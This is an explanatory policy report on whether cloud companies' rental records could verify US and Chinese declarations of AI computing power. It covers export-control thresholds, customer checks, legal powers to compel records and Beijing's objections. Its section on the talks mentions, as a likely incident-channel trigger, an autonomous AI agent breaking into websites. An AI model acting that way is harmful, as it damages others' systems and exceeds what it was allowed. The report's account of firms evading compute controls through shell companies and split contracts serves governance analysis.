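# Cloud-provider evidence between rival AI powers: would China accept it, could every country owe it, and how should it be weighed?

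## Why cloud companies' records matter between the United States and China

Cloud-provider evidence means the business records of companies that rent out computing power, when a government or an international body uses them to work out a foreign company's capacity for artificial intelligence (AI). A cloud provider has to know who its customers are, how many chips each has reserved and whether they have paid. These records matter to governments mainly when a Chinese customer rents computing power from an American provider in a third country. The provider may then know more exactly how much computing power the Chinese firm has there than any foreign government could learn from Beijing.

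No treaty uses cloud companies' records. In writing, the United States and China have agreed to little more than talks on the risks of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Computing power is of interest because a stricter agreement might be able to verify it. Algorithms and trained models are files, which are easy to copy and hide, but training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks in buildings with a conspicuous power supply. If two rivals promised to keep their training runs below some size, or to announce large ones in advance, outsiders could hope to count the chips.

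### How companies rent AI chips

A developer that needs chips can buy them and install them in its own building, or it can rent them from a cloud provider. The rental contract covers either a block of chips for months or years or capacity by the hour. The developer's engineers connect over the internet from wherever they are, upload their code and training data, start the run, and download the finished model. The chips stay in the provider's racks, and the provider keeps them powered, cooled and repaired and meters their use.

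US export law mostly deals with things that move. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes "remote access" as the use of chips in another company's data centre, typically through rented capacity, with no transfer of hardware, software or technology to the customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced American chip could therefore often rent time on the same chip abroad. BIS moved to restrict this practice in a rule of mid-November 2026.

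Public figures on the scale of this business are poor, but Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, told data-centre operators in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. A limit at that level makes sense only if some operators were getting nearly half or more of their business from Chinese customers.

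A cloud company's record of a rental, or provider record, consists of the customer's identity, the result of any check on who owns or controls the customer (a know-your-customer check, or KYC), the contract, the chips reserved, the hours used and the payments.

### What a state's own declaration leaves out

The obvious way to verify a limit on computing power is to have each state declare how much it has. Officials can most easily do this by territory, counting the data centres on their own soil and comparing the result with customs data and electricity use.

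Suppose a state honestly declares its data centres, which hold the equivalent of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while its companies rent another 20,000 H100s in South-East Asia. The declaration is correct but omits a sixth of the computing power that the state's companies can use. That sixth may also matter disproportionately, because hundreds of users may share the chips at home, while a single AI laboratory may rent all 20,000 abroad for one training run, which is the kind of activity an agreement would exist to catch.

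The country where a data centre is located could fill part of the gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their power use and their imports of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs. These figures indicate a facility's size but not who rents it, so a cluster rented by a Chinese company would be counted as Malaysian capacity. If Malaysia declared the chips because they are on its territory and China declared them because a Chinese company uses them, adding the two declarations would count the same chips twice.

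A treaty could avoid the double count by asking each state to declare separately what its companies rent abroad, listed by provider and location. But the state would have to get these figures from its own companies, which may have rented through a reseller or a subsidiary in Singapore and may prefer not to say so. The state may also know about a rental and leave it out. A foreign government reading the declaration cannot tell either case from one in which the company rented nothing.

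### Comparing the declaration with the provider's record

The foreign government can compare the provider's records with the declaration made by the customer's state. The state declares how much computing power a company used at a particular provider during a particular quarter, and the provider's files contain a second account of the same rental. To compare the two, both sides need a common unit. US export rules have one in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. An H100 rates about 16,000 TPP, so 12 million TPP is about 750 H100s.

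Suppose China declared 12 million TPP for one of its companies at a provider in Malaysia, but the provider's files listed 3,000 H100s, or 48 million TPP, under the same customer. Somebody may have concealed three quarters of the rental. But the company may also have reserved 3,000 chips and switched on only 750, or the provider may have booked another firm's usage under the wrong parent company. If the provider's figure were the lower one, suspicion would fall on the provider for hiding business it should not have taken. Even matching figures would not confirm each other if the Chinese ministry had copied its number from the provider's invoices.

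American providers' records also cannot cover data centres that Chinese companies run for themselves inside China, or what one Chinese company rents abroad from another. So the value of the comparison depends on how many providers take part.

The American cloud companies with the most records are the hyperscalers, the industry's name for the biggest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Their Chinese counterparts are Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, which all also run data centres outside China. Europe has providers such as OVHcloud in France. In the Gulf, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia are building AI capacity with state backing. A customer turned away by one group can try another. President Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers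 few results* (2026). If he carried that out, more of the foreign rental market would presumably go to companies whose records are harder for Washington to obtain.

Governments are involved because providers seldom hand over customer files voluntarily. A government can usually put legal pressure on a provider with its headquarters or a data centre in the country, so both the American and Malaysian governments can usually do so for an American company's site in Malaysia. A compelled record is a provider record that a government has obtained by legal force and then passed on. Under a treaty, each country would presumably have a national authority to collect its providers' reports, and an international verification body would weigh them against the declarations. That body does not exist, so today the government that obtains a compelled record chooses where to send it.

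### Credibility and reciprocity

Relying on these records raises two separate difficulties, credibility and reciprocity. Credibility concerns whether the record is true and who can tell. Reciprocity concerns whether the other side owes the same kind of report under the same conditions.

If Washington presented an American company's files as evidence, Chinese officials would see a document from a rival government, taken from a database they could not open. Somebody could have altered it. More plausibly, every line could be genuine, but Washington could have left out lines that did not suit its case. An international official without access to the provider's systems would be no better placed to judge. Only the accused company could tell at once whether the document was accurate and complete, by checking its own invoices, but its denial would be worth little because a guilty company would also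 deny the rental.

Reciprocity would remain a problem even if everybody agreed that the records were accurate. American providers would be exposing Chinese customers while the records of Alibaba or Huawei stayed in China. A treaty can impose the same duty on all providers, but the effect would still be lopsided. Chinese developers have had a strong reason to rent American chips abroad, and American developers have little reason to rent from Chinese clouds, so the rule would reveal many more Chinese names than American ones, at least at first. It would also reveal American developers' use of capacity in Europe and the Gulf if it bound providers there.

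A remedy for one of these problems can make the other worse. Extending the duty to Chinese, European and Gulf providers makes the arrangement fairer, but the verification body must then judge files from many more companies, whose governments might pressure them. Closer checking makes records more believable, but it requires outsiders to look inside a provider's systems, which no government is likely to permit unless its rivals do too. A proposal therefore has to address both forged or incomplete records and equal treatment.

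### Where the talks between Washington and Beijing stand

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade negotiations. A spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry said it belonged to the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The China-US AI dialogue takes the stage") on the Taiwanese news site UDN.

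President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the two sides then formally announced the dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical texts, which provide for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council refers to AI. Neither passage mentions chips, data centres or cloud companies.

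The channel's contents are still undecided. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

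At a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on the evening of 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the next meeting would lead to a channel for the two countries to notify each other of risks and an exchange of norms for testing large models, according to Hong Kong's Phoenix Television (carried by ifeng as *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"*, 2026, and dated 11 November, Hong Kong time). Testing norms concern how a developer examines a model, and they would not require either state to disclose how much computing power its companies have.

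Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

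A day later Trump told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not describe them or give a timetable, KJZZ reported. Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement.

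Trump's two positions are compatible if he objects to worldwide rules but not to a deal between two governments. But a deal between only the United States and China would not bind European or Gulf cloud providers, and Chinese companies could rent from them without appearing in either side's reports. A duty that also bound those providers would look much more like the global regulation that Trump rejected in Shenzhen.

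UDN reported that both sides had confirmed another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November and were again preparing for it through the trade mechanism. None of the accounts of the talks up to 25 November mentions declaring computing power or using cloud records to check such declarations. Outside suggestions have also focused on other topics. Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next") proposes that the governments discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

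Rented computing power has come up around the talks as a grievance. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that remote access "has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), and China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the new rule. Bessent also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and BIS says the November rule was written by and at the direction of his department and the National Security Council. If he proposed sharing cloud records for verification, his Chinese counterparts could reasonably ask whether the Treasury also meant to use them to enforce chip controls.

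The incident channel is still the closest thing to a working model. Triolo describes companies reporting to their own government, which passes on what crosses a threshold. Cloud providers could be required to report the same way. But a government sends incident notices only occasionally, about failures among its own companies or on its own networks. Cloud reports would arrive at fixed intervals, whether or not anything had gone wrong, and would name the other side's companies. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information, and customer files are among the most sensitive commercial information.

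## What the records show about Chinese customers, and how Washington obtains them

A cloud provider usually knows how a customer's chips are connected, in addition to the customer's identity, ownership checks, chips, hours and payments. The provider's engineers have to lay out the network before the service starts, and a customer who wants thousands of chips to work on one problem needs much faster links between them than one who wants many small machines.

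Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments could use much of this information without reading anything the customer has stored. They proposed that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, as banks do when they check identities and keep records for anti-money-laundering authorities. Providers would secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify some of what their customers do and in some cases cut a customer off. The proposal was meant for national regulators, but a treaty would draw on the same records.

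### What a provider can and cannot see

Multiplying the number of chips by the hours they ran and by their peak speed gives an upper limit on the computing a customer has done. A customer that runs 3,000 H100s for 30 days uses 2.16 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, the format developers commonly use for training, so the customer cannot have done more than about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The real total will be well below that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

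Usage patterns can also indicate what kind of work a customer is doing. When a large model is trained, thousands of chips exchange results continually, so a customer rents them as one block with fast links and runs them close to full load for weeks. Serving a finished model to users, known as inference, needs smaller groups of chips, and the load rises and falls with users' daily activity. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably learn to tell the two apart from billing information and basic data on hardware use. They also consider evasion an unsolved problem, since a customer who knew the method could add dummy work to disguise a training run.

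Providers may not have kept the data that such a method needs. Cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect customers' privacy, although they have the technical means to do so (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank). Their records are therefore likely to be most reliable on the information they need for billing.

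A provider cannot learn other facts without opening the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues give two examples: the type of data used in a training run and whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation. They suggest that "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields a customer's work even from the provider, could eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but that needs more research.

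KYC checks can miss a customer's real owner. Suppose a Singapore company with three employees rents 2,000 chips and pays from a Singapore bank, and a developer in Shenzhen owns it through two holding companies. The provider's file on the Singapore company may be complete and accurate but still not include the developer's name. Tan lists anonymous shell companies among the ways to defeat controls on cloud access, as well as virtual private networks, which conceal where a user connects from.

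A developer can also spread its work over several data centres. If it rents 5,000 chips from each of three providers, each provider's file correctly shows 5,000, and only someone who collects all three files and finds the same parent company in each will see the total of 15,000. A single training run is hard to split this way because the chips must exchange results so often, but a developer can easily divide experiments, data preparation and inference.

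### What American companies' files miss

The largest gap is in the data centres inside China that Chinese companies run for themselves. When one of these companies trains a model on its own chips, there may be no outside customer, rental contract or payment, so even a fully cooperative provider would have no second record to compare with a declaration. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use as well, so that a company cannot avoid them by not naming itself as a customer.

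Chinese companies operate the American-branded cloud services sold in mainland China, because licensing rules there reserve the business for domestic firms. 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Azure, Sinnet runs Amazon's Beijing region, and NWCD runs its Ningxia region. Microsoft and Amazon know what technology they have supplied, but their partners hold the customer accounts.

Two reported deals show that Chinese companies also use large numbers of advanced chips abroad through providers other than the American hyperscalers. According to Tan, the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, through a data centre in Indonesia. INF Tech was training AI systems for financial and scientific applications. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for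 access to 15,000 B200s, one of the Blackwell models.

The reported price of the Tencent deal works out at $80,000 per chip, which is about $3 an hour over a three-year contract or about $1.80 over five years. An outsider who knows only the total cannot tell how long Tencent will have the chips or whether it uses them all. The Japanese provider's files would show both, but Washington cannot simply ask for them as it could with Microsoft or Amazon.

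It is unclear how much of the foreign rental market the American companies hold. Tan reports that US hyperscalers are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity on five- to seven-year contracts. He does not say how many of those customers use American providers. He thinks Chinese companies probably rent in the United States as well, though much less is known about this. He also thinks most prefer third countries because they know Washington can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

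American files can therefore establish a minimum for a Chinese company's computing power abroad. If China declared that a company rented nothing, a genuine file from an American provider showing 5,000 chips in the company's name would prove the declaration wrong, but the company could still have 15,000 chips in Japan even if the American file showed none.

### The 12 million TPP threshold

The US rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to make data centres abroad find out who their Chinese customers are. Its central provision, a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies from certain countries. Katten's *Commerce Department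 Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists these as Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them, so the rule covers a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary.

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840, rounded to 16,000. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, which gives 36,000 TPP. Reaching the threshold therefore takes about 333 B200s or 750 H100s. These ratings come from the chips' published speeds, and an exporter's formal classification could differ a little.

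| | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 750 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent, Japanese provider | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |

The INF Tech row assumes that its chips rate the same as a B200. Tencent's contract would exceed the threshold 20 times over even if a B200 rated no higher than an H100.

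WilmerHale calls the threshold of 750 H100s notably low. It says the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and nobody enforced, would have let companies export more than twice that amount without a licence as a low-volume order. Tan, writing before the new rule, thought INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt a leading model to new uses but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one.

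A threshold far above 750 H100s would have let a company rent enough chips to repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in weeks. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained V3, its model of December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The same run would take about five months on 750 H100s. It would take less than four days on Tencent's 15,000 B200s if the work spread perfectly over all of them, which it would not. V3 is no longer at the frontier, but it caused alarm in Washington when it appeared.

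The count covers a single data centre or several "linked data centers". Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as separate sites whose networks let them operate as one pooled resource. Suppose a provider offers a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of four sites. Each site provides 4.8 million TPP, well below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, their combined 19.2 million TPP crosses it. If the customer rents 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers, it has 33.6 million TPP in total, but no provider crosses the threshold.

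It is less clear whether different customers' rentals count together toward the threshold. Katten describes the threshold as applying to computing power for "a" company from a restricted country, and advises data centres to keep a total for each customer group. WilmerHale describes it as a total for all the companies the rule covers. Ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would use 16 million TPP at one data centre, which would exceed the threshold on WilmerHale's reading but fall far below it on Katten's. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another client alert, identifies the aggregation method as a key issue on which companies should consider commenting before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

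### What the rule sends to Washington

Section 744.24 works mainly through the chip supplier and places no general duty on cloud companies to send the government a list of their Chinese customers. When a data centre in Malaysia, for example, orders new servers, the supplier must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers, and be able to give that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the supplier must presume a prohibited use unless, as Katten explains, it can resolve the doubt before shipping. A data centre that wants more American chips therefore has a commercial reason to examine its customers and share the results.

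The checks extend beyond the customer who signs the contract. Holland & Knight notes that BIS also wants to catch companies outside China that rent the chips and then train models for Chinese firms. A provider is especially unlikely to know about this, since it would have to see the customer's own contracts or rely on the customer's word.

Chips already in a foreign data centre can come under the rule if their use changes (National Law Review, 2026). If a cloud company bought 5,000 H100s for a Japanese bank and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer, it would need BIS's permission, even though the chips had not moved.

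BIS would learn customers' names directly in a few situations. One involves commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media use to rank products or posts. Computing power used only for this purpose needs no licence, but the supplier must send BIS the customer's identity, the total TPP and a description of its checks, according to Katten. This customer-level report therefore covers the use that worries Washington least. BIS has opened a filing route for the reports that certain exclusions require.

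Licence applications should produce more. Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions", a phrase Morrison Foerster quotes from the rule. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant" here, though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. WilmerHale adds that BIS does not specify which prohibition such a licence would lift. A data centre still has good reason to apply if it expects to buy more American chips, but less reason if it has finished building or can buy chips elsewhere.

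An earlier rule gives an idea of what BIS may ask for. In January 2026, BIS began to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applicants must list remote users located or headquartered in China, and buyers must check their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the US government has asked for similar checks through individual licences and agreements with other governments.

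Washington may learn about past rentals from the companies themselves. BIS says an older provision, section 744.23, already required a licence for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company was to use more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. BIS invites companies that broke this rule to report themselves. Nvidia's instruction to keep Chinese business below half, which Tom's Hardware reported, is consistent with this threshold. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about earlier deployments as contestable, so companies may be reluctant to report conduct that a court might later find lawful.

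The monthly reports record chip shipments and are not a customer register. They belong to a separate part of the rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if BIS receives a report on each shipment by the first business day of the following month. The exporter files these reports, according to Morrison Foerster, A&O Shearman and Katten's detailed explanation, although Katten's opening summary says the American recipients do.

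According to National Law Review, a report lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its export classification, its TPP, the quantity and the date. If Microsoft received 10,000 chips in Malaysia, BIS would learn that Microsoft had them there, but not who rented them unless the supplier named a tenant as an additional end user. The exemption covers only the licence for those five countries. WilmerHale says section 744.24 contains no exception for data centres that American companies operate, so Microsoft would still need to monitor how much it rented to Chinese customers.

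The arrangement may face a court challenge. BIS had supported changing the law to cover remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate it, and WilmerHale doubts that the existing statute supports every part of the rule. If a court struck down section 744.24, foreign data centres would lose their main reason to hand over information about their customers.

### Other powers to obtain the files

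The US government came closer to requiring direct reporting in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed customer-identification rules for cloud companies. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Heim and colleagues saw the proposal as the beginning of a record-keeping role for providers and wanted to extend it to domestic customers.

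The department had not finished the rule when President Trump took office a year later and revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which was the basis for the training reports. That did not automatically cancel the identity checks, because they were based on an order Trump himself had signed in January 2021. The November rule instead works through the supply of chips.

According to Tan, the Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would extend the legal definition of an export to cover remote use, and once BIS wrote the rules, cloud providers would have to verify that their customers were unrestricted or had a licence. The bill would cover data centres both in the United States and abroad. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed a revised version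 by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Investigators can already demand records from an individual provider. The CLOUD Act of 2018 made clear that a provider under US jurisdiction must produce data in its possession, custody or control wherever it stores the data. This includes data on a server in Johor that Amazon or Microsoft controls. But the act did not create a general right to search. Under the older statute it amended, investigators can use a subpoena to get basic account details, such as a name, the length of service and the means of payment. More detailed usage records generally require a court order, and stored content requires a warrant. Investigators need grounds connected with a crime to get either an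 order or a warrant.

Because of that condition, the size of a Chinese rental gave prosecutors no reason to ask a judge for the files while renting 15,000 chips was legal. The November rule changes this, because a wilful breach of export controls is a crime. BIS can also inspect records and issue subpoenas under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The new restrictions have therefore increased the government's ability to compel records.

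Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government, without suspecting a crime, to direct American communications and cloud companies to help it collect information on foreigners outside the United States. Each year a special court approves the categories of collection and the procedures, but not the individual targets. In 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help. In principle, intelligence agencies could obtain a Chinese developer's messages and stored files, which may show what it was training. Tan thinks this may give Washington a view of Chinese AI development, but calls its value an open question. Public sources do not show how often agencies have used section 702 for this purpose.

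None of these powers gives a regular overall picture. A subpoena concerns a particular case, and section 702 collection follows intelligence priorities. If an agency asked for one Chinese company's records in March and another's in October, it could not tell whether either company had moved elsewhere in between, even if both sets of records were accurate.

### Whether Washington could pass the records on

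US confidentiality law would complicate giving these files to an international body but does not rule it out. The Export Control Reform Act bars public disclosure of information from licence applications, required reports and investigations unless the Commerce Secretary determines that releasing it is in the national interest. An international body that kept the information secret would not be the public in the ordinary sense, and the Secretary could make that determination if lawyers thought it necessary.

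Another statute, the Trade Secrets Act, makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Customer names, prices and reserved capacity would usually qualify. Officials would need a law, a valid regulation or the Secretary's determination, and they would probably want firmer authority than a diplomatic promise before sending the files abroad every three months.

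Congress has provided such authority before. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 protects confidential business information that companies report under the treaty, but allows the government to share it with the treaty organisation and other member states under the treaty's confidentiality rules. A similar statute for computing power could specify which body may receive data, which data it may receive and how it may use them. Without one, the administration of the day would decide on each transfer, and could release a file that embarrassed Beijing while withholding one that cleared a Chinese company.

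Material the government obtained under section 702 would be much harder to share. It is normally classified, and even a short extract can reveal which company helped or which account the agencies were watching. The government could declassify a conclusion such as "the company used 15,000 chips" and keep the provider's records secret, but the body would then have only an American assertion.

### How a restriction can shrink the evidence

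The November rule encourages providers to learn more about Chinese customers and to have fewer of them. Katten advises data centres to screen beneficial owners, ask customers whether they are training models, track the computing power of each customer group and include audit rights in contracts. These measures would greatly improve the records, but Katten also recommends contract terms that prohibit use by companies from restricted countries. If a provider adopts those terms, its records will show clearly that it turned a Chinese customer away, but not what the customer did next.

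Suppose ten Chinese companies each rent 2,000 chips from American providers. The files show 20,000 chips. After the rule takes effect, three companies obtain licences and stay, four move to providers that do not report to Washington, and three keep their chips through shell companies that the KYC checks miss. The files now show 6,000 chips under Chinese names, while the ten companies still use 20,000. An official who looked only at the files would conclude that Chinese use had fallen by 70%.

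The rule applies to American chips wherever they are, so a Chinese company does not escape it by renting the same chips from a Malaysian or Emirati provider, though that provider's compliance is harder to check. Tan thinks data centres could buy Chinese chips instead, but notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe near-term shortage of AI chips for export. Washington has tried to discourage evasion by warning that it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate it, according to The Vanguard USA.

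Companies that stay have a stronger reason to conceal themselves. Before November, large contracts were legal, so a Chinese company could sign one in its own name. Tan describes these rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit. Now a contract for 3,000 chips in the company's name can trigger a licence requirement, so it may prefer four contracts for 700 chips each, signed through subsidiaries or resellers with providers whose data centres are unconnected. Tan reports that checks on physical exports already stretch BIS, and these contracts would be harder to find.

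Data centres in the United States may be an exception. Section 744.24 concerns chips that suppliers send abroad, and Tan explains that sales to companies operating in the United States are not exports under BIS's current powers. Chinese companies could apparently still rent chips there, which would give Washington better access to their records than it has now. Before the rule, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would push Chinese firms towards American ones, but he also says they prefer third countries because Washington can collect records more easily in the United States.

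Licensing policy may determine how much evidence remains. BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. If it approves a rental, the customer can continue under its own name, the provider has a reason to keep an accurate file, and BIS knows the agreed amount. If it refuses most applications, or takes so long that customers give up, more and more of the records will be about companies that have already left.

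## Whether China would accept American companies' records

Chinese officials do not appear to have said publicly whether they would accept an American cloud company's records as evidence about a Chinese firm. They have criticised the American rules that would produce such records, and in September 2026 they rejected accusations about how Chinese AI companies had used American services. Any answer is therefore an inference from their statements and from China's treatment of foreign evidence in other fields.

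### What Chinese officials have said

On 29 January 2024 a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about the Biden administration's proposal that cloud companies identify foreign customers who develop AI. The draft covered customers' names and IP addresses, which identify internet connections, according to IBTimes UK's *US Wants Cloud Giants To Snitch On Foreign Clients*. Wang Wenbin, the ministry's spokesman, replied that AI called for coordination, "not decoupling, severing of chains or fence-building", and urged the United States to respect fair competition. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2024*, he did not complain about privacy or suggest that American companies would misreport the names. The reporter had described the plan as a way to cut off Chinese firms' access to servers, and Wang answered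 that point.

Officials reacted more sharply to the November 2026 rule, which restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that on 17 November Guo Jiakun, another Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction". Chinese officials use "long-arm jurisdiction" when Washington applies American law to conduct outside the United States. The same day, the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but said it hoped to resolve the dispute through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

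A data centre in Malaysia now examines its Chinese customers because an American rule gives it little choice. If the results reached an international body, China could reject them on the same jurisdictional ground as it rejects the rule, without disputing the figures. Chen Hong, who heads an area-studies institute at East China Normal University, told Global Times that Washington was turning domestic export controls into control over the world's digital infrastructure. He also complained that the rule keeps exemptions for eligible American companies. Those exemptions cover chip shipments to five countries, not the limit on Chinese customers, but Beijing could easily cite them as unequal treatment.

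A dispute in September came closer to the question of cloud records because it concerned what American companies know about their Chinese users. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cyber-defence agency accused Chinese developers of "distilling" American models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's output. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies alleged Chinese firms had broken the American companies' terms of use by several routes and had bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* adds that the agencies named six companies and described millions of exchanges. These details presumably came from the American companies' account records.

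China's Commerce Ministry replied a day later that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis. It also said that distillation was a normal practice and that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry was thus disputing the evidence and also arguing that the conduct would not be wrong. Xinhua's account doesn't mention a request for the underlying logs or an offer to question the companies. The ministry also accused American security agencies of intervening on behalf of private commercial interests, according to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It could make the same accusation about cloud records, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with Alibaba, Tencent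 and Huawei.

Although the ministry publicly rejected the accusation, it offered talks on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, and the two governments held a dialogue on AI later that month.

These statements do not rule out accepting records that China had agreed to exchange under a treaty. The officials objected to American measures that would cut Chinese companies off or punish them. But nobody had publicly proposed such an exchange to them, so their silence does not suggest that they would agree.

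### Reasons to refuse

An American company's records would reach China through the American government, which Chinese agencies already accuse of misusing companies' data. *Volt Typhoon III*, published in October 2024 by China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), describes how American intelligence agencies obtain user data from the servers of Microsoft, Google, Apple and others under section 702, and claims that those agencies increasingly influence and control Microsoft. The American government does have the power to obtain user data under section 702, but the claim about control is weaker, because CVERC infers it from such things as an AI system that Microsoft built for intelligence agencies.

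CVERC also argues that American agencies fabricate evidence. It describes Marble, a toolkit that disguises who wrote a piece of malware and can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic. Marble's existence does not prove that anyone used it to frame China. But a list of chip-hours would be easier to change than malware, and Chinese officials could object that they had no way to rule out a forgery, without having to prove one.

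Even an accurate record could do harm. A cloud contract lists the chips a customer has reserved for the coming months, so a competitor who learned that a Chinese developer would go from 2,000 chips to 15,000 in March could guess when its next large training run would start and roughly what it would cost. The Chinese government may also prefer to keep the total uncertain, since a high figure would give Washington a reason to tighten its controls and a low one would be evidence that the existing controls were working.

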